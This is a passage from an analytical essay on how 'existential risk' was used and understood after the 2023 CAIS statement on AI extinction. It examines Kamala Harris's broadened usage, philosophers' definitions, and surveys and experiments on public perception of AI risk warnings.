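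One version of this suspicion is that companies use fear as advertising. The Google researcher François Chollet told Heaven that if companies want the public to believe in the power of their work, "it's a good idea to make them fear it". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The web address of the Los Angeles Times report still contains the question "is it a marketing ploy", though the headline now on the page doesn't.

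The other version is about regulation. Jenna Burrell, research director of the institute Data and Society, suspected that executives had spoken up because real restrictions were coming. She thought the companies' current business would be safer if regulators concentrated on a superintelligence that didn't exist yet. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who funded its work.

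On the Effective Altruism Forum, some people discussing the *Statement on AI Extinction* responded to the suspicion that its signatories were acting out of self-interest by saying that most were academics, who had no AI products to sell. Another member thought the suspicion might still apply to academics, because professors can sign a warning about extinction and carry on as before, but would be expected to change something if they signed a warning about harms they contribute to.

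AP's report contains better evidence on the companies' motives. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign the March letter calling for a pause. Senior people from all three then signed a sentence that didn't commit them to any specific action, so they gave up little. They may still have been sincere, since someone can believe a danger is real and think a pause is the wrong response. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Hinton, who had just left Google, and for McKibben and the academics, who had no AI company to protect.

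CAIS published only a sentence and a list of names, without an argument, so readers had to judge the statement by how far they trusted the people who signed it. Most news reports named Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first or among the first. The signatories' motives therefore matter more here than they would in most arguments, though they don't settle whether AI could cause extinction.

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about nuclear weapons. In a 2023 *Q&A* in Columbia Journalism Review, Mike Laws asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, whether AI researchers who warned about their own technology were any different. Mecklin avoided the comparison and said only that his contributors held a variety of views. The Bulletin's history shows that people who build something dangerous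 can be sincere about the danger, though its founders were not competing to sell the bomb.

Jon Allsop and Laws were less careful in the interview's introduction. They wrote that even if experts disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, their debate seems to make it "an existential question", and that journalists may have to get used to covering it "on such terms". AI does raise a question about human existence, so the phrase is accurate in the older, plain sense of "existential". But that is a reason to report the disagreement, not to call AI existential before anyone has settled it. Mecklin said more precisely that a machine superintelligence "might pose an existential threat to humanity", and that scientists still disagreed about whether and when anyone would build one.

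## The dispute over whether present harms are "existential"

On 1 November 2023, five months after the CAIS statement, Kamala Harris used "existential" in two senses in a speech at the American embassy in London. Harris, then US vice president, was in Britain for Rishi Sunak's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which she joined the next day. She said that people call some dangers from AI existential because they could end humanity. Then she asked whether an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm doesn't face something existential too.

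Critics of the AI companies had been making a similar point since the spring. Some scholars have developed more careful versions of it, arguing that present harms matter to humanity's survival because of what they could lead to. Others have found that Bostrom's definition is unclear in borderline cases.

### From humanity to one pensioner

The table follows Harris's argument in order, using the White House transcript.

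| Harris's example | What she said about it | Sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks and bioweapons made with AI | They could endanger "the very existence of humanity" | Extinction-only |
| Harms that AI is already causing | To many people they "also feel existential" | Unclear |
| A faulty algorithm removes a senior from his healthcare plan | Existential "for him" | Relative if he will die without treatment, otherwise intensifier |
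| An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes | Existential "for her" | Probably intensifier, unless her life is in danger |
| Biased facial recognition sends an innocent young father to prison | Existential "for his family" | Relative if the family breaks up, otherwise intensifier |
| Disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction | Existential "for democracy" | Relative |

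Harris began with a fair account of what people meant by AI's existential threats, although a bioweapon that endangers "the lives of millions", as she put it, need not endanger all 8 billion of us. She then changed the meaning with the word "feel". Losing a job or a marriage can certainly feel like the end of the world. But in her four questions she dropped "feel" and asked whether each harm *is* existential.

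Some of Harris's examples are as severe for one person as extinction would be for the species. A pensioner who dies for lack of treatment would be a personal, terminal case on Bostrom's grid. The prisoner might also qualify if he were never released, but Harris asked about his family instead.

She meant to broaden the meaning of "existential". The next day she told reporters that "the definition of an existential threat may differ depending on who is involved", according to a transcript at the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. A 2023 briefing note from her staff, in the same archive, distinguished "potentially catastrophic risks" from "societal harms that are already happening" without using the word "existential".

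### What the papers kept

Most of the news reports conveyed Harris's definition more fully than her questions. Reuters (2023), in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks*, quoted her remark about the existence of humanity and her question about democracy. It mentioned the pensioner and the deepfakes only as examples of harm, without calling them existential. In The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI risks*, "existential" first appears in quotation marks and refers to cyberattacks and bioweapons. The article quoted her remark about harms that "feel existential", but it left out all four questions and contrasted "everyday threats" with threats to the human race. A reader of only these two reports would still have thought that an existential threat from AI was mainly a threat to humanity.

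The Spectator printed all four questions to mock them. In *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI*, Angus Colwell objected that people already wrongly imprison one another and spread disinformation without AI. This is a reasonable point about causes, but a man who loses his health cover is harmed just as much even if clerks used to make the same mistake. Colwell's main complaint was that Harris had talked about civil rights when the issue might be that AI "might kill all of us".

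News outlets differed in how much of Harris's qualification they kept. The National (2023), an Emirati newspaper, reported that losing access to healthcare would "feel existential" for those affected. The New York Times headline left out "feel": "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". The White House included that headline in a round-up of coverage, *ICYMI*, available at the American Presidency Project.

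Journalists were still interpreting the speech differently when Harris ran for president in 2024. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* quoted her remarks on the existence of humanity and said she had acknowledged AI's existential risks. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) focused on her questions and reported, also correctly, that she was "broadening the definition" beyond extinction. A news report republished by the Tech Oversight Project (2024), an American campaign group, called the speech "a gentle rebuke" to Sunak for a summit too focused on existential risks that had not materialised.

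### The Bletchley Declaration

On the day Harris spoke, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text about AI that does not contain the word "existential". The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The Bletchley Declaration deals with the two kinds of danger in separate paragraphs. One covers AI in housing, jobs, health and justice, and calls problems such as bias and privacy "critically important". The other covers the most capable models, which it says could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or because people fail to control them. "Catastrophic" is less exact than the "extinction" of the CAIS statement, but the separate paragraphs make it easy to tell which harms the governments meant.

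Harris's point about democracy also appears in the British government's account of the discussions, the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some participants suggested that AI's effects on society might "pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality", without calling these present harms existential. Participants also noted that governments could work on present harms and on the most advanced models at the same time.

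### Whose existence?

Harris never explained why anyone should use one word for both kinds of danger, but Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, had given a reason that May. Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, and Geoffrey Hinton had told CNN that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker said she took his remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me," and called it "stunning" that anyone could deny that such harms were existential.

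Hinton used "existential" to refer to the survival of the species, and in that sense he was right that a biased algorithm is less serious than a machine that kills everyone. Whittaker was using the word for the survival of the people affected, and she was right that some present harms qualify. She also speculated that he feared losing his place among the most powerful people in the world.

Her argument is stronger without that guess. A threat to existence is always a threat to the existence of someone or something, which in English need not be humanity. A person who dies because a hospital's software was wrong loses everything, however many other people survive. Calling a threat "existential" also claims priority for it, as the scholars of securitization recognised. If the word may refer only to humanity, people whom AI is already harming will always come second to people who may never be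 harmed. Those who set that rule are mostly well-paid researchers and executives, who are less likely than others to lose their health cover because of an algorithm.

This is a good argument for taking present harms seriously and for asking who decides what counts as urgent, but a weaker one for changing what "existential" means. If anything that could kill one person is existential, then so are heart disease and icy roads, and the word just means "deadly". Anyone who wanted to talk about the end of humanity would need a new word, and if that word also came to suggest priority, the same critics would have the same reason to object.

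The wider sense also makes it harder to tell what money is for. In her speech, Harris announced that ten foundations had promised $200 million for work on AI, and she listed its purposes as workers' rights, transparency, preventing discrimination, innovation in the public interest and international rules for responsible use. In her sense of the word, a reporter could accurately have written that foundations were giving $200 million to reduce existential threats from AI. Many readers would have thought the money was for preventing engineered plagues, which was not on the list. The same confusion can arise over laws. A law against "existential threats" could create a right to appeal against an algorithm's decision, which might save the pensioner's health cover, or it could require new models to be tested for knowledge of deadly viruses. Neither law would address the harm targeted by the other.

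Other critics of the industry have kept the narrower meaning and attacked the idea behind it. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, much as Harris did, but contrasts them with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". The Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview with the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League instead uses the wider meaning in its title, *Why AI Bias Is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*. Both put present harms first, but only the Scientific American piece makes clear what "existential" refers to.

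Many of these critics believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this is supposed to happen. Talk of existential risk is said to attract hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, let companies keep discussion on the future, and lead politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

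Swoboda and colleagues found the link to investment unproven. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present problems. They noted that many people besides executives had signed the CAIS statement. These points don't settle whether the warnings make the public care less about present harms, which is a question for experiments.

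### Present harms as causes of a later catastrophe

Harris's examples could also matter to humanity's future by making a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) made this argument before ChatGPT came out, and it kept Ord's definition of existential risk. It also used his term "existential risk factor" for something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves us less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries fighting might build worse weapons and use them.

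AI could work in a similar way without being as clever as a human. If the United States and China believe they are in a race to build it, they may skip safety precautions and cooperate less on other dangers, such as pandemics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also discussed technology companies' growing power over governments and AI's effects on the information people rely on. On this account, one pensioner's loss of health cover would not be a risk factor, but disinformation could well be, because people who can't agree on the facts will respond badly to an emergency.

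Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, went further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), where she argued that present harms might combine into an existential catastrophe. She calls the familiar kind of existential risk "decisive", because a single event causes the catastrophe. Her example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone because people might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

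In the other kind, which she calls "accumulative", many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage, and society becomes less able to absorb the next shock. The damage spreads because economies, governments and armies depend on one another, and some of it reinforces itself. For instance, if a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they may resist, and the government may respond by watching them more closely. Each round further weakens democratic institutions. Eventually society crosses a threshold, after which a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

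Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, these harms have not ended civilisation, but deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices such as smart refrigerators and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems have made markets unstable.

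In this scenario, a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because years of fake material have taught people not to trust anyone. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and no country can help the others. In a healthier world, the blackout might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

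Kasirzadeh's definition requires a collapse to be unrecoverable, and the obvious objection is that people have recovered from earlier collapses of civilisation. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, citing the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, but not much of a reason to think that it would be permanent. Covid is also an odd example, since the world recovered from it.

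She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms well enough to predict the result. She answers that the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is more realistic than the paperclip story, and that regulators could watch for warning signs as they do in finance. She admits that researchers would still have to develop the monitoring and test the theory with simulations.

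Kasirzadeh answers those who want separate words for separate problems by describing a "risk fragmentation problem", in which one group of experts studies bias, another studies extinction, and nobody watches for dangers that build up between the two. That may well happen, but the solution is for the groups to talk to each other, which they can do without using the same word for both problems. She herself notes that some social harms have no existential implications and that the rest have them only in combination.

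### The blurred edges of the technical sense

People who defend Bostrom's meaning against Harris's have to say exactly what it is, and specialists don't fully agree. Torres pointed out that facts alone can't settle what humanity's "potential" is. Someone who admires technology may think we fulfil it by spreading through the galaxy, and an anarcho-primitivist by going back to hunting and gathering. The word "permanently" is also a problem, because a civilisation that lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered would not, strictly speaking, have suffered an existential catastrophe.

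Torres also imagined scientists copying the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, makes itself superintelligent, exterminates humanity and builds a thriving civilisation among the stars. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled a great deal of its potential, so under the wording of Bostrom's 2002 definition this is not an existential catastrophe, though Bostrom plainly would count it as a catastrophe. Torres suggested defining the victims as the present population "or any future population that we care about", which covers this case but makes the definition depend on what "we" care about.

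In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) considered a different problem case, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If humanity does escape, its potential was not permanently lost, so whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe seems to depend on what happens centuries later. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

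Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 100 and that both extinction and endless dictatorship are worth 0. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of flourishing, the expected value of its future is 0.9 × 100 = 90. A dictatorship then takes over, which cuts the chance of flourishing to 1 per cent and the expected value to 0.01 × 100 = 1. The future has lost about 99 per cent of its expected value, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if people later escape. If the regime then makes escape impossible, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call that a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the remaining expected value.

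In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested 90 per cent as the threshold for "a large fraction", but thought that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. If the chance of escape were 40 per cent, the takeover would mean a loss of 50 of the 90 units, about 56 per cent, and would be existential by the 50 per cent standard but not by the 90 per cent one. A war that lowered the chance of flourishing from 90 to 85 per cent would mean a loss of about 6 per cent. It would not be an existential catastrophe by either standard, but it would be a risk factor of the kind Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

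The same arithmetic shows why accumulative risk is awkward for a definition based on events. If ten separate AI harms each remove 8 units, the value falls from 90 to 10, a loss of 89 per cent. Yet none of them destroys even half of what was left when it happened, so no single step is an existential catastrophe by the 50 per cent standard. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes on this, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Her scenario counts only if one treats the whole decline as one long event.

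Greaves found other difficulties. Suppose the dictators have secretly made their regime unbreakable while everyone else still hopes it will fall. When people discover the truth, they will expect a much worse future, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over. She therefore prefers to consider only the changes an event would cause in humanity's prospects, and not what it would reveal about them.

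Greaves also showed that the new definition doesn't require permanence. In her example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could be as great as the loss from extinction. She thought it might be sensible to exclude such cases by requiring permanence, since the dangers people actually worry about would all make the whole future worse.

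In a footnote, she expressed some sympathy for the complaint that "existential" is the wrong word for catastrophes in which nothing obviously ceases to exist. She wrote that the broader idea would ideally have another name, though one could also reply that humanity's flourishing future does cease to exist. A leading philosopher of the subject therefore partly agrees with newspaper readers who take "existential" to mean extinction.

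### Narrower or wider?

Swoboda and colleagues found people on both sides of the AI debate using the terms loosely. Buolamwini's criticism of the focus on existential risk moves between weapons that kill, individual deaths and structural violence. Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" for the same thing. Because most of the discussion is about extinction, Swoboda and colleagues proposed that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction.

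That would match what many people already understand, but it would leave permanent tyranny without a name. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had given better advice ten years earlier. They recommended saying "extinction risk" wherever it would do, since everybody understands it. They recommended keeping "existential risk", which they admitted was jargon, for unusual cases. CAIS did much the same in 2023.

What these proposals do to Bostrom's meaning depends on whether they keep its humanity-wide scope and its permanence.

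| Use of "existential" | Humanity-wide? | Permanent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harris's three personal examples | No | Only if the person dies or never recovers |
| Harris on democracy | She did not say | She did not say |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's risk factors | Yes, in the catastrophe they make likelier | Yes, in the catastrophe |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Yes | Yes by definition, though her example doesn't establish it |
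| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected value | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Swoboda and colleagues' extinction-only proposal | Yes | Yes, but it leaves out disasters that humanity survives |

By this test, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and separately Kasirzadeh, add causes of existential risk without changing what "existential" means. A reader who accepts their arguments will worry about more kinds of AI, but still about the fate of humanity. Harris changed the meaning when she applied the word to harms to one man, one woman and one family.

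Her question about democracy is harder to classify. If she meant that disinformation might ruin the next few elections in some countries, the threat is local and those countries could recover. But if disinformation helped end democracy everywhere, and surveillance then made it impossible to restore, the result would be an unbreakable world dictatorship, which Bostrom counted as an existential catastrophe in 2002.

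## What readers understood, and how the warnings changed their views

Three days after CAIS published its statement, researchers began asking Americans whether they agreed with it. Others have since shown people frightening headlines, asked them what might cause human extinction, and tested which warnings would get them to sign a petition. We can learn a good deal from these studies about people's attitudes to the danger, but much less about what they think "existential risk" means.

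### Who agreed with the statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, whether they agreed with the CAIS statement. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) adjusted the 2,407 usable responses to match the adult population and estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the results of three other surveys that used the same statement.

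| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters (YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates (their student association) | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| People at a Harvard talk on AI and extinction, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

People could agree with the sentence without expecting AI to kill them. Elsey and Moss also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of people saw no chance. But the median was 15 per cent and the mean was 26 per cent, because some people gave very high numbers. Earlier surveys were skewed in the same way. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked about extinction from any cause within 50 years and got medians of 1 per cent or less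 but means of 11 to 18 per cent, according to the forum post *public opinion about existential risk*.

The form of the question also affects the answers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from a set of phrases instead of giving a number, and an estimated 66 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". That is hard to reconcile with the June poll, which asked for a number and got a median of 15 per cent. Worry about AI hardly changed between the two polls (71 per cent worried a little at most in April, and 68 per cent in June), so the change in format is a more likely explanation than a change in opinion.

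### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities then showed the statement to 1,101 new people and asked them to explain their answers. Moss and a colleague assigned each comment from the 342 who disagreed to one or more categories.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
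| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many respondents who prioritized other problems objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. One thought it unfair to put AI "on the same scale of negativity". These respondents were shown CAIS's own word, "alongside", and many still took it to mean "on a par", as several newspapers had. Some may have seen the headlines first, but the journalists' reading was evidently natural.

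"Extinction" was not perfectly clear either. One person wrote that pandemics and nuclear war, unlike AI, were really serious and life-threatening. This respondent either thought AI very unlikely to cause extinction or didn't take the word literally. Another argued that if governments regulate AI, "it does not need to be extinct". The statement doesn't include the word "human", and this respondent apparently thought it was about the extinction of AI.

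About 80 people said AI would not cause extinction, but some of them still worried about AI. One thought the greater danger was governments using AI against their own people. Someone who feared a permanent world dictatorship of that kind would believe that AI poses an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, but could still reject the CAIS sentence.

Hardly anyone dismissed the warning as science fiction, although campaigners had long feared that people would. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had already wondered whether that fear was outdated, after a poll in which 46 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction. It reported the poll in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023).

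These comments are useful as examples, but the percentages are rough. Rethink Priorities didn't adjust this sample to match the population, and it warned that people may invent reasons for an opinion they hold on other grounds. It also didn't ask respondents what they took "extinction" to mean.

In a comment below the results, a reader wrote that 55 per cent of Americans considered AI an existential threat in February 2023, although the poll hadn't used the word "existential". Rethink Priorities replied that the pollsters, from Monmouth University, had asked how worried people were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and that 55 per cent were very or somewhat worried. Those respondents may have worried about the threat without believing that it would happen.

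### Before and after a warning

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness group, tested the effect of real news coverage. It recruited 350 Americans on Prolific and showed each of seven articles or videos to 50 of them. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. If AI placed higher on someone's second list than on their first, the group counted this as increased awareness.

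Awareness increased in 52 per cent of those who read an item from The Economist and 48 per cent of those who saw items from CNN, CNBC or Time (the last by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky), compared with around 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. People also raised their estimates of the chance of extinction by an average of 4 to 11 percentage points.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more people, since over 80 per cent of participants trusted The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time to some degree, compared with 55 to 62 per cent for Fox News. But the items also differed in content and length, and with 50 people in a group, the gap between 52 and 30 per cent is only 11 people. The study also had no comparison group that read about something else. Anyone who has just read that AI might end humanity will have AI in mind when asked about extinction a few minutes later,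 so it is more surprising that about half the participants still did not move it up their lists. They may have found the argument weak or misunderstood it, but the lists don't show which.

The Harvard survey has similar limits. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. They answered AI Impacts' question about the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, with the added assumption that nobody outside the AI companies did much to slow those companies down.

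The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent band to the 60 to 80 per cent band. Most people (54) kept the same answer, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Newcomers changed their answers most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

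Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves. They acknowledged that the audience had chosen to come and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Their question about probability covered more than extinction, which is unusual in surveys of the public. As with AI Impacts' survey, though, there is no way to tell how much of each answer was about extinction alone.

### What people name as a cause of extinction

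The Observatory has continued to ask Americans which three causes of extinction they think are most likely, without showing them anything first. It counts people as aware of existential risk from AI if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology".

| Survey | Share who named AI |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
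| Later in 2026 | 34% |

In its report on the first two surveys, the group described the rise from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent as growth of 178 per cent, but it was 78 per cent. With 300 participants, each of the later figures could be about five percentage points too high or too low by chance. The rise from 24 to 34 per cent is probably too big to be chance, but it is less certain that people on Prolific are typical of the country.

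The December 2025 report called the method rough and said that the Existential Risk Observatory's 24 per cent was not "a very meaningful number" by itself, because some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take every question seriously. The update, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, repeats the warning for the new figure. A reader of the earlier report also objected that the method would count someone as unaware if they knew all about the danger from AI but thought three other dangers more likely.

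The Observatory asked about human extinction but reported the answers in its headline as awareness of existential risk. Someone who feared a permanent dictatorship run with AI would have had no reason to mention that fear. AI Impacts, by contrast, had asked a broader question and labelled it "extinction".

In Britain, Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 1,452 adults in the summer of 2024 and estimated that 9 per cent of the public would name AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, 17 per cent picked AI or robots. Perhaps people don't think of AI until someone suggests it, or they think of it but don't say so for fear of looking silly.

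Climate change was the most common answer, at 58 per cent, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent) and pandemics (37 per cent). Climate scientists don't expect warming to wipe out humanity. Respondents had to give three answers, so some may have listed climate change while thinking it very unlikely to cause extinction. Others may disagree with the scientists, or may use "extinction" for a disaster that many people would survive. If many respondents used the word that way, CAIS's choice of "extinction" over "existential" made its warning less clear to the public than it hoped.

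### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

Many critics of the CAIS statement thought that fear of extinction would make people care less about biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how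 significant their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
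| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024, US | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024, US | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024, US | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | May 2024, US and UK | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June 2024, US | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | May 2024, US and UK | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but only just |
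| Impact | June 2024, US | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because researchers who test dozens of hypotheses will find some apparent effects by chance. Only one rating fell, in May 2024, and it did not fall when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people in June. This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss present harms. Participants in every group thought those harms were more likely than existential ones.

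Participants rated the *impact* of the two about equally, which is odd if one of them is human extinction. A ten-point scale may be too short, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can give extinction only a 10. Or some participants may have imagined something less than extinction.

Distraction could also happen in ways that these ratings would miss. A participant can rate both dangers 9, but newspapers have limited space, and a parliament that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument, but considers the warnings' effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention an open question. Swoboda and colleagues looked at public and political attention and found that concern with immediate harms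 had not declined, and in some cases had grown, while people were also discussing existential risk. That doesn't show how much attention those harms would have received without that discussion.

The main limit of these experiments for the history of the word is that the groups read about different subjects, so the results measure the effect of reading about an existential danger, regardless of the wording of the headlines.

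### Which warnings make people act?

In October 2025 the campaign researchers Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 people saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

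Jobs and children ranked highest of the six themes, and existential risk ranked lowest. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method forces people to choose, which prevents them from calling every message important, but it also means that some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower a theme's score, as a message about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

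Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the result partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death. They acknowledged having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI, and their own results give some reason to doubt it, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death but did better. Another of their explanations, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, more easily fits the success of messages about jobs and children.

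The test compared subjects, not wordings. A message about extinction lost to messages about unemployment and children, and it might have lost by the same margin whether it said "existential", "extinction" or "the end of the human race". The result also doesn't contradict the 59 per cent who agreed with CAIS. Agreeing that something should be a global priority requires no sacrifice, and most of those Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all.

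### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No researchers appear to have asked a representative sample of the public what "existential risk" means, or compared "existential" with "extinction" while keeping everything else the same. Grist asked in a Twitter poll what "existential threat" means, but only in connection with climate change.

Some pilot studies by Rethink Priorities come closest. In one, about 2,100 Americans rated how much they liked several ideas connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Some people saw only the name of each idea, some only a description and some both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had identical descriptions, about threats such as pandemics and nuclear war "that place civilization at risk", so any difference in their ratings when people saw both name and description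 would come from the name.

Rethink Priorities reported that "global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular in every form. An earlier test apparently had a similar result. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in a comment on the forum post *long termism vs existential risk* that the term "global catastrophic risk" had done "a fair amount better" than "existential risk", but another forum member looked for the data and could not find it.

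These results measure liking, and people can like a phrase they misunderstand. The shared description also doesn't mention recovery, which separates the two ideas. One result that does bear on understanding is that, for most of the names, people gave more neutral answers when they saw the name alone. Rethink Priorities thought this might be because the names were unclear without an explanation.

In another of the pilots, about 1,400 Americans saw work on AI risk described either as making AI safe through research and regulation or as preventing threats that could cause "the extinction of humanity". Across all the causes in the study, people generally preferred the milder description, but the difference varied a lot. For pandemics, mentioning "the destruction of humanity" made no apparent difference. The two descriptions of AI differed in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect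 of the word "extinction".

Researchers could run a better experiment cheaply. They could write a short news report about a warning from AI scientists in four versions that differ only in one phrase: "a risk of human extinction", "an existential risk", "an existential threat to humanity" or "an existential threat". Each participant would read one version and describe, in their own words, what would happen if the scientists were right. They would then say whether the warning covered each of these outcomes: everyone dies, most people die but the survivors rebuild, a dictatorship rules the world forever, or millions lose their jobs.

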